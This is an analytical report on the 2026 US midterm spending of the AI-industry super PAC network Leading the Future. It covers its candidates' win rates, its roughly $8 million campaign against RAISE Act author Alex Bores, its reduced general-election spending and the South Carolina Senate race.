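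Letlow's win was the most striking of these because she was challenging a sitting senator, Bill Cassidy, who lost the primary. However, Cassidy was one of the few Republican senators running without Trump's support. *Trump's endorsees won 96% of their primaries in 2026* (Conroy and Yang, 2026) reports that the president had endorsed 13 of the 16 Republican senators on primary ballots. In Louisiana he endorsed Letlow. The super PAC's $667,000 in spending helped her, but Trump's opposition was a much bigger problem for Cassidy.

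AI industry money went to both sides in that race, too, so Letlow's win cannot be treated as a simple victory for AI over an opponent. Citation Needed's *Elections* shows that AI companies and executives had given $141,000 directly to Cassidy's campaign, though direct donations to a senior incumbent are common in any industry and these may have had nothing to do with AI policy.

Two other House members won Senate nominations with the network's support. Barr, running for an open seat in Kentucky, received $676,000. Barry Moore received about half as much in Alabama. He won in a runoff, according to The League, a credit union association that also supported him. In South Carolina, the network had spent $374,000 on Lindsey Graham. Darline Graham later won the Republican nomination there in a runoff and became the candidate the network spent the most on in the general election.

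Most of the Democrats Think Big backed in the June primaries were incumbents. It spent $638,000 on Rob Menendez in New Jersey, $599,000 on Jimmy Panetta in California and $571,000 on Joseph Morelle in New York. It spent smaller sums on Yvette Clarke in New York and, in May, on Val Hoyle in Oregon. All five won.

Think Big spent $1.11 million supporting Ritchie Torres, more than it spent on any other Democratic incumbent. That was well under half of the $2.83 million that White found AI and crypto super PACs had spent supporting him in the primary. Even if the spending helped Torres, Think Big's effect would be hard to separate from that of the other groups. He also had the usual advantages of an incumbent.

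McAdams had lost his seat in Congress in 2020 and was trying to return in a Utah district that a court-ordered map had made much more favorable to Democrats. Think Big spent $1.13 million supporting him. That much money could make a big difference in a primary with no incumbent, but McAdams had also been mayor of Salt Lake County and was probably the best-known candidate from the start.

McAdams and Torres won on 23 June, the day Bores lost. By then the network had been active in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In mid-July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

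### Washington, Wyoming and Massachusetts

The largest late Republican investment was in central Washington, where Representative Dan Newhouse was retiring. McKinney, a Yakima County commissioner, had Trump's endorsement. Her main Republican rivals were Jerrod Sessler and Matt Boehnke, a state senator. OPB's *For Republicans planning post-Trump future, one race in Washington is worth watching* (2026) described Sessler as an anti-establishment outsider and Boehnke as a moderate in Newhouse's style.

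Washington's primary mattered more than the number of candidates suggests because the top two advance regardless of party. If both had been Republicans, McKinney would have faced a second expensive contest in November, with Democratic voters free to choose the Republican they disliked less. *McKinney leads in race to replace WA Rep. Dan Newhouse in Congress* (Cornfield, 2026) reported that she and a Democrat, John Duresky, were comfortably ahead of the nine other candidates on 4 August. In a reliably Republican district, a Democrat was the best opponent she could have hoped for. The network's $779,000 may have helped her stay ahead of Sessler and Boehnke, but Trump's endorsement would also have helped.

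Hageman needed less help. She was Trump's choice for Wyoming's open Senate seat and won the 18 August primary "handily", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American Mission had spent $333,000 supporting her.

The last contest, on 1 September, is a better test of the network's influence. Seth Moulton gave up his House seat north of Boston to run for the Senate, leaving an open Democratic primary. Think Big spent $705,000 on Koh, who had worked in Biden's White House. Tram Nguyen, a progressive state representative, seemed to be gaining on him late in the campaign. GBH (2026), Boston's public broadcaster, listed endorsements for Nguyen from The Boston Globe's editorial board, the state attorney general and Representatives Ayanna Pressley and Lori Trahan. Another candidate had also dropped out and asked her supporters to vote for Nguyen.

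Trahan's endorsement makes it harder to treat the race as a vote on AI. She had co-written the June draft on suspending state AI laws, which was closer to what the network wanted than most Democratic proposals were, but she endorsed the opponent of the candidate the network was paying to promote.

Koh won with 41% to Nguyen's 29.5%, with nearly all the votes counted. An advantage in advertising could have helped him hold off a late challenge, and Public First's side hardly tried to offset it, with Transformer recording only $30,910 in spending against him. But Koh's campaign also had more money than any other, as GBH noted, and Biden and Kamala Harris both recorded videos endorsing him. The Philadelphia Inquirer called his victory "relatively easy" and gave most of the credit to those endorsements, mentioning the super PAC's help only in passing. Koh won by more than 11 points, so Think Big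 would have needed to move a lot of votes to change the outcome.

### How unusual was the win rate?

Nearly half of the 35 candidates were already in Congress. Eleven were defending their seats, and another five (Barr, Hageman, Hern, Letlow and Moore) were House members running for the Senate. Incumbents rarely lose primaries. Of the 88 Trump-endorsed Republican incumbents who faced a challenger, 85 won, according to Conroy and Yang.

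Trump's record is a useful comparison because he also prefers candidates who are likely to win, and he and the network often backed the same people. His endorsees won 96% of their 2026 primaries, the same rate as the network's in CNBC's July count, when it had won 25 of 26 decided races. Conroy and Yang found that Trump's rate was 88% among endorsees who were not incumbents and had opponents.

The network did slightly better than Trump's rate among comparable candidates. Eighteen of the 26 were not defending a seat, and 17 of those 18 won. At Trump's rate, about two would have lost instead of one. A difference of one race could easily be luck. The network could also avoid difficult contests more easily than a president whose party expects him to take sides, and it could wait for the result of a first round, as it did with Sell.

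The wins of Kingston, Gober, Bean and perhaps Koh and McAdams are the hardest to explain by the candidates' existing positions. All five ran in primaries without an incumbent, and the network spent between about $700,000 and $1.14 million on each. One or two of them might have lost without the advertising, but all five had money, connections or name recognition before the network got involved. Only Jackson depended on the network for most of his support.

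## Why did it spend $8 million against Alex Bores, and did it work?

The network's most expensive primary was in Manhattan, where Think Big spent about $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress. The network supported none of his rivals. The $8.1 million was 22% of the network's spending on the 2026 elections, by Citation Needed's count. Bores lost on 23 June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the AI safety law that made Bores a target.

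### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a 35-year-old former computer engineer, was in his second term in the New York State Assembly when he entered the race for the 12th District in October 2025. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from the safe Democratic district, which runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park.

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had led the push for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The act addresses catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems, such as help with building a biological weapon. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a yearly account of how it assesses and reduces these risks, and report any serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours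 of identifying it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or that make false statements, but private citizens cannot, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The sponsors had wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported that the final law caps them at $1 million and $3 million, close to California's limits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed the negotiated amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January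 2027.

### Why the network chose him first

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, a month before Hochul signed. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report. Bores said the network promised to spend $10 million. Common Dreams reported his reply that if its backers were scared of regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves".

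There was a practical case for targeting Bores. He wrote RAISE, the kind of state law that the network wanted Congress to override, and he was running for Congress. Hochul and the legislature had not yet settled the law's final text, so the announcement may have been partly a warning to them, though there is no evidence that it affected the negotiations.

These reasons do not fully explain spending so much in a district where almost any winner would favour regulation. Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, called it an odd place for Trump-friendly donors to invest (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). If the network had mainly wanted a friendlier vote in Congress, it could have looked for a candidate to support. Opposing only Bores makes more sense if the network wanted other politicians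 to take notice.

Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, told The New Republic that the network wanted members of Congress to see "complete political destruction" as the consequence of regulating AI. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said he thought the message was that legislators who push AI rules without the industry's input should expect an attack. Bores's campaign claimed that the network's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him, in a passage quoted in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The network itself gave a policy reason, with Vlasto saying that Bores's legislation would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats".

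### From state regulation to Palantir

In its first ad, in December, Think Big focused on the network's real concern, warning that laws like RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", Michigan Public reported. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the ad.

In late January it switched to immigration, which mattered much more to Manhattan Democrats. Bores had worked at Palantir, a data company that contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Think Big spent $326,000 on a new ad claiming that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Federal agents in Minneapolis had recently killed two people, and most candidates in the race, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE.

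Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims "false and defamatory". The campaign also wrote to the television stations, which must carry a candidate's ads uncensored but can refuse a super PAC's. Think Big did not back down, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

The ad was partly true. City & State (2026) reported that Bores worked at Palantir from late 2014 until March 2019, and by then he was helping to lead its federal government business. Palantir held an ICE contract during that time. Bores said he never worked on it and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract. He also said he left because of Palantir's work with ICE, although that controversy had begun well before he left. Vlasto responded to the letter by demanding a full account of Bores's work and pay, but offered no evidence that Bores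 had worked on the ICE contract.

The attack was also awkward for the network because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto responded that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not Think Big, but the two groups share a parent committee.

As money arrived to support Bores, the network, which was itself funded by AI investors, also began to accuse Anthropic of buying him a seat. His rivals took up the accusation. Bores was the main target at a debate on 4 June, according to Fortune (2026), and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

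Public First's side campaigned on the RAISE Act. One of its ads, quoted by Wieder, described Bores as a computer engineer who "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote the act in response. Ads on both sides of this race openly discussed AI, unlike most of the AI groups' ads elsewhere.

### The money on each side

Think Big had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By early June it had spent $4.17 million, according to Transformer's records, so almost half of the final $8.1 million came in the last few weeks.

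Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic super PAC, entered the race in February with $450,000 in support of Bores. It eventually spent far more than Think Big, and Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* lists purchases in the final days including television time and a $3,330 billboard truck. Two independent groups also supported Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded You Can Push Back. Dream NYC's biggest backers were two employees who focus on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

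Published totals for the pro-Bores side differ mainly because they include different groups. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) gives one figure for Jobs and Democracy and another for three groups together. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives a total between those two. The highest figure based on FEC data is in AInauten's news summary, *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

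| Spent for Bores | Source | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | Jenkins | Jobs and Democracy alone |
| About $15 million | Stan | Credited to Public First, but probably includes another group |
| Nearly $19 million | Jenkins | Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC |
| $19.26 million | AInauten | The same three, plus $285,000 from the Guardrails Alliance |
| $21 million | Leading the Future, in The New Republic | Five groups, according to the network |

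Larsen's pledge of about $3.5 million and the $1.7 million that Dream NYC had spent by mid-June account for most of the gap between $13 million and $19 million. The network's own figure is nearly $2 million higher than any other count, and may include money that donors had promised but the groups had not spent.

Headlines about a $27 million fight between OpenAI and Anthropic come from adding $19.26 million to the $8.15 million spent against Bores. Naming the companies is imprecise, since OpenAI denies funding the network and Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections. Some OpenAI staff also donated to Bores's own campaign, despite their company's supposed side. They had given $57,500 by early June, compared with $186,000 from Anthropic staff, according to Transformer.

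### Why Lasher's win was not a clear victory for either side

Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg came third with 10%, and the other candidates, including the anti-Trump lawyer George Conway, finished in single digits, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

Lasher had strong support unrelated to the AI industry. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Hochul also backed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him. Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate, a natural pitch in a district that had kept Nadler in office for decades.

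Lasher and Bores disagreed little about AI. Lasher co-sponsored RAISE and supports a moratorium on building data centres, Axios reported. Brad Carson of Public First said shortly before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". On election night Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The network therefore spent $8 million, its largest expense of the year, and still got a co-sponsor of the law it had objected to. It may have gained a little, because Bores had technical knowledge and a national reputation on AI, and would probably have made AI his main subject in Congress. The winner may give it less time.

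Public First spent even more trying to defeat a candidate it was comfortable with. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the group had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion", and it could not. Some coverage called the race a draw. On policy, that is slightly unfair to Public First, because its preferred candidate lost but the winner also favours AI safeguards.

### Did the attacks stop Bores or help him?

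The margin was small enough for advertising to have mattered. If one in 18 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores, Bores would have won. The Palantir attack also targeted a real weakness, and The New Republic had suggested before the vote that Bores's old job there might put some Democrats off.

Think Big's $8.1 million and Bloomberg's $10 million come to about $18 million, nearly as much as the AI groups spent supporting Bores. Bores's allies outspent Think Big alone by more than two to one, but that seems to be weaker evidence against the idea that its money beat him once Bloomberg's spending is included.

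If the network had stayed out, Bores would have faced no attack ads from Think Big, but he would probably also have had much less help. Larsen said that his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI’s threats" against candidates who wanted regulation. Jobs and Democracy said it was in the race so that such candidates would not "have to stand alone against Big Tech".

The attacks also brought Bores publicity. On the day the network named him, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) predicted that this would bolster his reputation on AI safety. That month, Bores told WIRED he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning.

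Calvin is on Bores's side of the debate, and the polls support only part of this claim. One poll, cited by AI Directory when Think Big had spent about $2.4 million, had Schlossberg at 22%, Bores at 19%, Lasher at 14% and Conway at 10%. By 21 May, an Emerson College poll had Bores and Lasher close together, according to AIChief's *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*. Bores's final share was 16 points higher than in the first poll, but Lasher's was 25 points higher, without any publicity from AI super PAC attacks. Both men probably gained from undecided voters and Schlossberg's decline. The publicity may well have helped Bores become one of the two leading candidates, but it cannot explain his whole rise.

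Vlasto did not celebrate the result, telling Axios only that the network would continue to back candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. Vlasto could also have been cautious, because boasting would have supported Bores's claim that the industry was trying to destroy him, and the network had little to boast about given Lasher's views.

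Bores told Jenkins that the race had moved AI from a "minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics. That may be truer for donors and politicians than for voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

### Did it deter other legislators?

A week before the vote, Bores (2026) argued in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, that his race would show other politicians whether anyone could restrain AI at all. Cass made the same point more bluntly, saying that members of Congress are "rarely known for their acts of political bravery". Even if the ads did not cause the defeat, they can deter any legislator who thinks they might have, or who dreads a campaign like the one Bores went through.

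The same legislator would also have noticed the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf. Kovacevich described Public First's message as a promise to support politicians who lead on AI regulation. Bores also lost a crowded primary by only about four points, so his defeat was not much of a warning.

Some early evidence points against deterrence. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a state Senate primary on the day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had responded by campaigning against AI super PAC money. But Fiefia did not face $8 million in attack ads, and he is only one legislator. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because a politician who decides not to introduce a bill leaves little trace.

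The network's later behaviour probably weakened the threat. According to Citation Needed, nearly all its spending against candidates in the 2026 cycle went on Bores, and it spent nothing against any Republican. In July Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered good on AI safeguards, but the network did not campaign against any of them.

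## How far did its spending fall after the primaries, and why?

The network's spending fell 63%, from about $27.4 million on the 2026 primaries to about $10 million on the general election. Outside groups as a whole spent about four times as much on the general election as on the primaries. The network nearly stopped supporting Democrats, while its support for Republicans fell only slightly, mainly because it spent heavily on one Senate race in South Carolina.

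### The size of the fall

The primary figure of about $27.4 million is the $19.2 million that the network spent supporting candidates, by Sledge's count, plus the $8.16 million it spent against Bores. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same analysis. Stan, citing WIRED's post-election report, gives a final figure of about $10 million. That fits the totals for the network's three spending arms, which come to about $37.5 million for the whole cycle, leaving $10.1 million for the general election. The post-general reports, which committees had to file by 3 December, are unlikely to change this much, because super PACs must report all but the smallest independent expenditures within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election.

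The network's spending had fallen 73% by late October. The Bores race accounts for part of the fall, since the network had no target like him in November. Excluding that race, spending was down 61% by late October and 48% by the end of the campaign. But one race also dominated its general-election spending. The network spent about $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina, including nearly everything it spent after 26 October. Excluding both races, its spending fell 73%, from $19.2 million to about $5.2 million.

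These figures count runoffs with the primaries, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) does for crypto money. The choice makes little difference. If the $579,000 spent on Tom Sell's runoff in Texas counted as general election spending, the overall fall would be about 61% instead of 63%.

Transformer's tracker gives a much lower total. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, Gage (2026) used it to put all pro-industry spending at $27.9 million on 6 November, nearly $10 million less than the total for the network's three arms alone. The tracker follows a chosen list of committees and relies on FEC filings, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. This doesn't explain the gap, because the network's committees are on the list and the higher totals also come from FEC filings.

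Missing records are a more likely cause. Gage notes that the tracker had only $3.2 million for Graham. Three weeks earlier, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), in Transformer's own newsletter, had put the network's spending higher, at $28.4 million. A running total should not fall during the last weeks of a campaign, although it can when the tracker replaces old filings with amended ones. If the tracker were right, the network would have spent almost nothing on the general election.

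### Support for Democrats nearly stopped

Subtracting each arm's primary spending from its final total gives a rough split of general-election spending by party. The Republican figure includes Building the Future.

| Spending | Primaries | General election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $10.2 million | About $8.6 million | Down 16% |
| Supporting Democrats | $9.1 million | About $1.4 million | Down 84% |
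| Opposing Bores | $8.16 million | None | Down 100% |
| Total | $27.4 million | About $10 million | Down 63% |

These are estimates, because the primary figures and the final totals come from different counts, but they add up to WIRED's $10 million. Excluding South Carolina, spending in support of Republicans fell by about 63%, a smaller drop than the one for Democrats. About six-sevenths of the general election spending went to Republicans, compared with just over half in the primaries.

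### How much money was left

The network had enough cash to spend far more. The figures often given for its balance do not all measure the same thing. They are $70 million at the start of 2026, $31 million in mid-July and just over $20 million after the election. The $70 million was the network's own claim, about $20 million more than its super PACs had reported.

Axios reported that Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, excluding money held by its affiliates, after giving $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. It had held $51.1 million at the end of March, according to Transformer's tracker, so almost all of the drop came from transfers within the network. The affiliates still had some of that money. They had received $40 million from Leading the Future since December and about $750,000 from outside donors, while a July version of Citation Needed's profile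 put the network's spending on candidates at $24.7 million. The whole network may therefore have had as much as $47 million at midyear, less whatever the affiliates had spent on other things.

By late October, the network's latest reports showed $34 million, according to Sledge's analysis. Stan's figure of just over $20 million is for the end of the cycle. Hashim and Irwin had already written in mid-October that the network had "over $20m", which may have left out a committee or been a cautious description of a larger sum.

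The network also had spending beyond its independent expenditures on federal candidates. It received about $76 million, spent about $37.5 million on candidates and had just over $20 million left, so about $18 million went elsewhere. Staff, polling and consultants would account for some of that, as would the $5 million that Build American AI received in 2025. The federal figures would also exclude any money spent on Byron Donalds's race for governor of Florida.

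### Was the spending early by design?

A group that concentrates on safe seats will probably spend most of its money before the general election. After Chris Gober won his Republican primary in Texas, for example, more advertising could have done little to improve his chances. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) also noted that the parties' main super PACs, the only ones able to match the largest outside groups, rarely spend heavily in primaries.

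Comparing the network with other groups gives some idea of how much this explains.

| Group | Primaries | General election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | $27.4 million | About $10 million | Down 63% |
| Public First's network | About $23.3 million | $1.1 million by 26 October | Down 95% |
| All crypto super PACs | About $77 million | About $94 million | Up 21% |
| All outside groups | $777 million | $3.2 billion | Up about fourfold |

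Party groups dominate the last row, which comes from PaidForPolitics, so it is a poor comparison for a committee backed by a single industry. Crypto is a better comparison because the network copied the method of Fairshake, which accounted for $154.5 million of the crypto industry's $170 million. The split in the table comes from adding up the sums in White's breakdown of how crypto's bets turned out.

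Crypto spending rose after the primaries because of one contest, the Ohio Senate race, where White found that the industry spent $64 million trying to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Without Ohio, crypto's spending fell by about 60%, close to the network's fall. White describes Fairshake's usual approach as spreading fairly small sums across races its candidates were always going to win. A fall of this size therefore seems normal for an industry group that mostly backs likely winners. The network had no November campaign on the scale of crypto's in Ohio.

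*How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) puts the two AI networks' primary spending at $50.7 million, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. Public First then spent nothing on general election races until shortly before 26 October. The 95% fall in its spending overstates how far it withdrew, because money it gives to other committees does not count as its own spending on candidates. In October, for example, it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat and longtime advocate of AI safety.

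Public First's three super PACs also had much less cash than Leading the Future. Axios' figures add up to about $2.1 million for the three at the end of June, so unlike Leading the Future, they needed more money from their donors or their nonprofit before they could spend heavily again.

A plan to spend early does not explain everything the network did. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that AI super PACs were saving money and preparing for competitive races. In July, Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, told Axios that the network's resources would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Neither statement suggests that the network was nearly finished. A plan built on safe seats would also have reduced spending on both parties, but support for Democrats fell much further.

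The safe-seat plan does not obviously explain why the network spent $5 million in November on candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can sometimes block a bill. The network backed 35 candidates in primaries and had spent for or against about 50 people by the end, so it was still adding names as its spending fell. One late choice was Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who received $200,000. Hashim and Irwin thought backing him was far from the network's original mission because he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

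### Had AI money become a liability?

*AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported at the start of October that even the AI industry's richest figures were holding back on political spending because it might do candidates more harm than good. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI.

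Opponents were using the issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertising about holding technology companies to account, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Many of the 2026 ads were about data centres or the cost of living, so the count is a poor measure of how often AI super PACs themselves came up. But one ad, in North Carolina, attacked Laurie Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC, which shows that opponents could use the network's support against a candidate.

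Candidates cannot stop a super PAC from spending, but they can publicly ask it to stay away, and the network would gain little from helping someone who resented the help. This would explain why support for Democrats fell so sharply, since Democrats were campaigning against technology companies and could hardly welcome help from those companies' investors. Hashim and Irwin also argue that the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some with partisan moves. However, most of the evidence is about the risk to candidates, and it includes few known cases of candidates refusing support.

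The spending in South Carolina doesn't fit this explanation well. The network put nearly half its general election money into a competitive Senate race there, about half of that through a new super PAC that openly favoured data centres. If it had concluded that its support was harmful, it may have thought that Republican voters would mind less, or that the seat was worth the risk.

Candidate advertising is also only part of what the network does, and some of its effort may have moved to the data centre campaign run by its nonprofit, Build American AI, where spending is harder to see. "Leading the Future is going dark," Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the rival group Public First, told Sledge. "Its biggest backers are walking away." But Build American AI's $50 million in late August was roughly as much as all the network's super PACs could have had in the middle of the year.

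### The Republican outlook

The network likes to back winners, and it may have decided to save its money because Republicans were heading for a bad midterm, in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Its spending on Aaron Flint in Montana is some evidence of this. The network had spent about $590,000 on him during the primary, and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its total after the election as $590,428. It apparently spent nothing more on Flint, even though the race had become competitive.

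The party totals do not fit this explanation. Spending in support of Republicans hardly fell, while spending in support of Democrats, who had the better prospects, almost disappeared. If the network had simply been following the polls, it would have shifted money toward Democrats.

Poor prospects can also lead a group to spend more. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) found that MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, spent over $170 million of its roughly $471 million total in the last three weeks. MAGA Inc. wanted to save Republican seats, while the network mainly wanted allies in the next Congress and so had less reason to spend on a Republican who was likely to lose.

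### Saving for 2028

After the election, Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort", according to Gage, and looked ahead to 2028. In mid-October, Hashim had predicted that the network and its remaining donors would regroup and produce a more partisan plan for that year. A group that hopes to influence legislators for years has reason to save, since unspent money can still worry them. But the network announced its long-term plans after a bad election, when they would have sounded better than admitting that it had misjudged the campaign.

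Weak fundraising gave the network another reason to save. It reported no new donations between July and September, and Greg and Anna Brockman had already decided not to give their expected second $25 million, an amount two and a half times what the network spent on the general election. The network still had at least $20 million available, so the missing gift cannot have forced it to stop spending. But if it wanted to keep about that much for 2028, the Brockmans' decision would have removed most of what it could otherwise have spent in November. This explanation seems more plausible than a plan to save from the start, because the network spent heavily in the first half of the year, when it still expected the money.

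### What Altman and other insiders said

Some people close to the network had lost confidence in it before the general election. Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, said in October that Conway regretted ever giving it money, according to Hashim and Irwin. Conway, a major Democratic donor, had given to Think Big, the arm whose spending fell the most.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known criticism when he said in a Politico interview in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, presented this as criticism of the whole industry's political spending. In the United States, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported the remark on 5 October as an admission of failure.

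Altman was speaking a month before the general election, when the network's candidates had won nearly all their primaries, so his remark was probably not about its win rate. He may have meant that the money had not made the industry more popular or brought it the laws it wanted. He was not announcing a decision by the network, since OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs Leading the Future. But Altman runs OpenAI, whose president was one of the network's largest donors, so the remark is unlikely to have helped the network raise more money.

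## What happened in the South Carolina Senate race, its largest general-election bet?

Annie Andrews, a Democrat and paediatrician, beat the Republican senator Darline Graham, the network's largest general-election bet, by 51.1% to 46.7%, according to the count Sataua reported the next day. Republicans had not lost a Senate race in South Carolina since 1998. Andrews had made the network's support for Graham a campaign issue, using the nickname "Data Center Darline".

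### How Darline Graham became the nominee

American Mission first supported Graham's brother, Lindsey Graham, spending $374,286 on him. He had been in the Senate for more than two decades and beat five challengers in the June primary without a runoff. Cook Political Report's *South Carolina Senate* (2026) rated the seat Solid Republican. Lindsey Graham died suddenly on 11 July.

Governor Henry McMaster appointed Darline Graham to serve until her late brother's Senate term ended in January. She had never run for office, and PBS's *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother* described her political positions as previously unknown. President Trump urged her to run for the full six-year term and endorsed her before she formally entered the race. Her main opponents in the special primary on 11 August were U.S. Representatives Ralph Norman and Russell Fry. Nobody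 won a majority, and Graham beat Norman in a runoff two weeks later with 52.5% of the vote, according to McGraw Hill's *Darline Graham Wins South Carolina Senate Primary*.

Nearly all the outside spending in that contest favored Graham. States Newsroom's *Here’s what happened to the late Sen. Graham’s leftover campaign dollars* (2026) found that groups spent at least $5 million supporting Graham and at least $4.9 million opposing Norman, but only $517,000 supporting Norman. Most of the money came from Palmetto Action and Security Is Strength, two super PACs that had previously supported Lindsey Graham. American Mission spent less.

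### Why the network spent so much there

When American Mission joined the runoff, the race seemed like many others it had invested in, with a contested nomination for a safe seat. On the day of the runoff, Michigan Public's *South Carolina U.S. senate runoff election will test Trump's endorsement* (2026) still described November as a safe Republican win. For a fairly small sum, the network could help choose a senator for the next six years. Supporting Graham also put it on the same side as Trump, whose goodwill it had already sought by backing Byron Donalds in Florida.

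Graham was friendly to the industry, at least on data centres. In an August debate, she said, "We need to build data centers" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Newsweek). By then, many other Republicans were moving away from that position.

The seat soon began to look less safe. In mid-September, *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger* (Wu, 2026) reported that most observers still expected a Republican win but that some polls had encouraged Democrats. By late October, *South Carolina's U.S. Senate Race* (Folks, 2026), an article on the state political site FITSNews, called the contest a virtual toss-up. The network kept spending on Graham, though it had apparently stopped spending on Aaron Flint in Montana, and three quarters of its money for Graham was spent after 8 October.

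A Senate seat was worth more to Leading the Future than Flint's House seat because there are only 100 senators. Graham's campaign was also short of money. The FEC's *GRAHAM, DARLINE* profile shows receipts of $1.92 million, apparently up to early autumn, while Andrews had raised $10.8 million by the end of June. Rouhandeh read the spending as a sign that the industry was "desperate to maintain allies", rather than that Graham was an outstanding champion of its cause. The timing supports this, though the network may also have been reluctant to abandon a candidate it had just helped to nominate.

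### How much the network spent, and when

The public totals for Graham grew quickly in October, and they do not all count the same committees.

| Date | Total supporting Darline Graham | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | Over $1.1 million | American Mission, according to Andrews's campaign |
| 8 October | $1.19 million | American Mission (Citation Needed) |
| 21 October | $2.29 million | American Mission and a crypto group, Fellowship PAC (Citation Needed) |
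| 30 October | $4.5 million | "AI booster groups" (Rouhandeh) |
| 4 November | Nearly $4.1 million | AI money in the runoff and general election (White) |
| 4 November | $4.80 million | American Mission and Building the Future (Sataua) |

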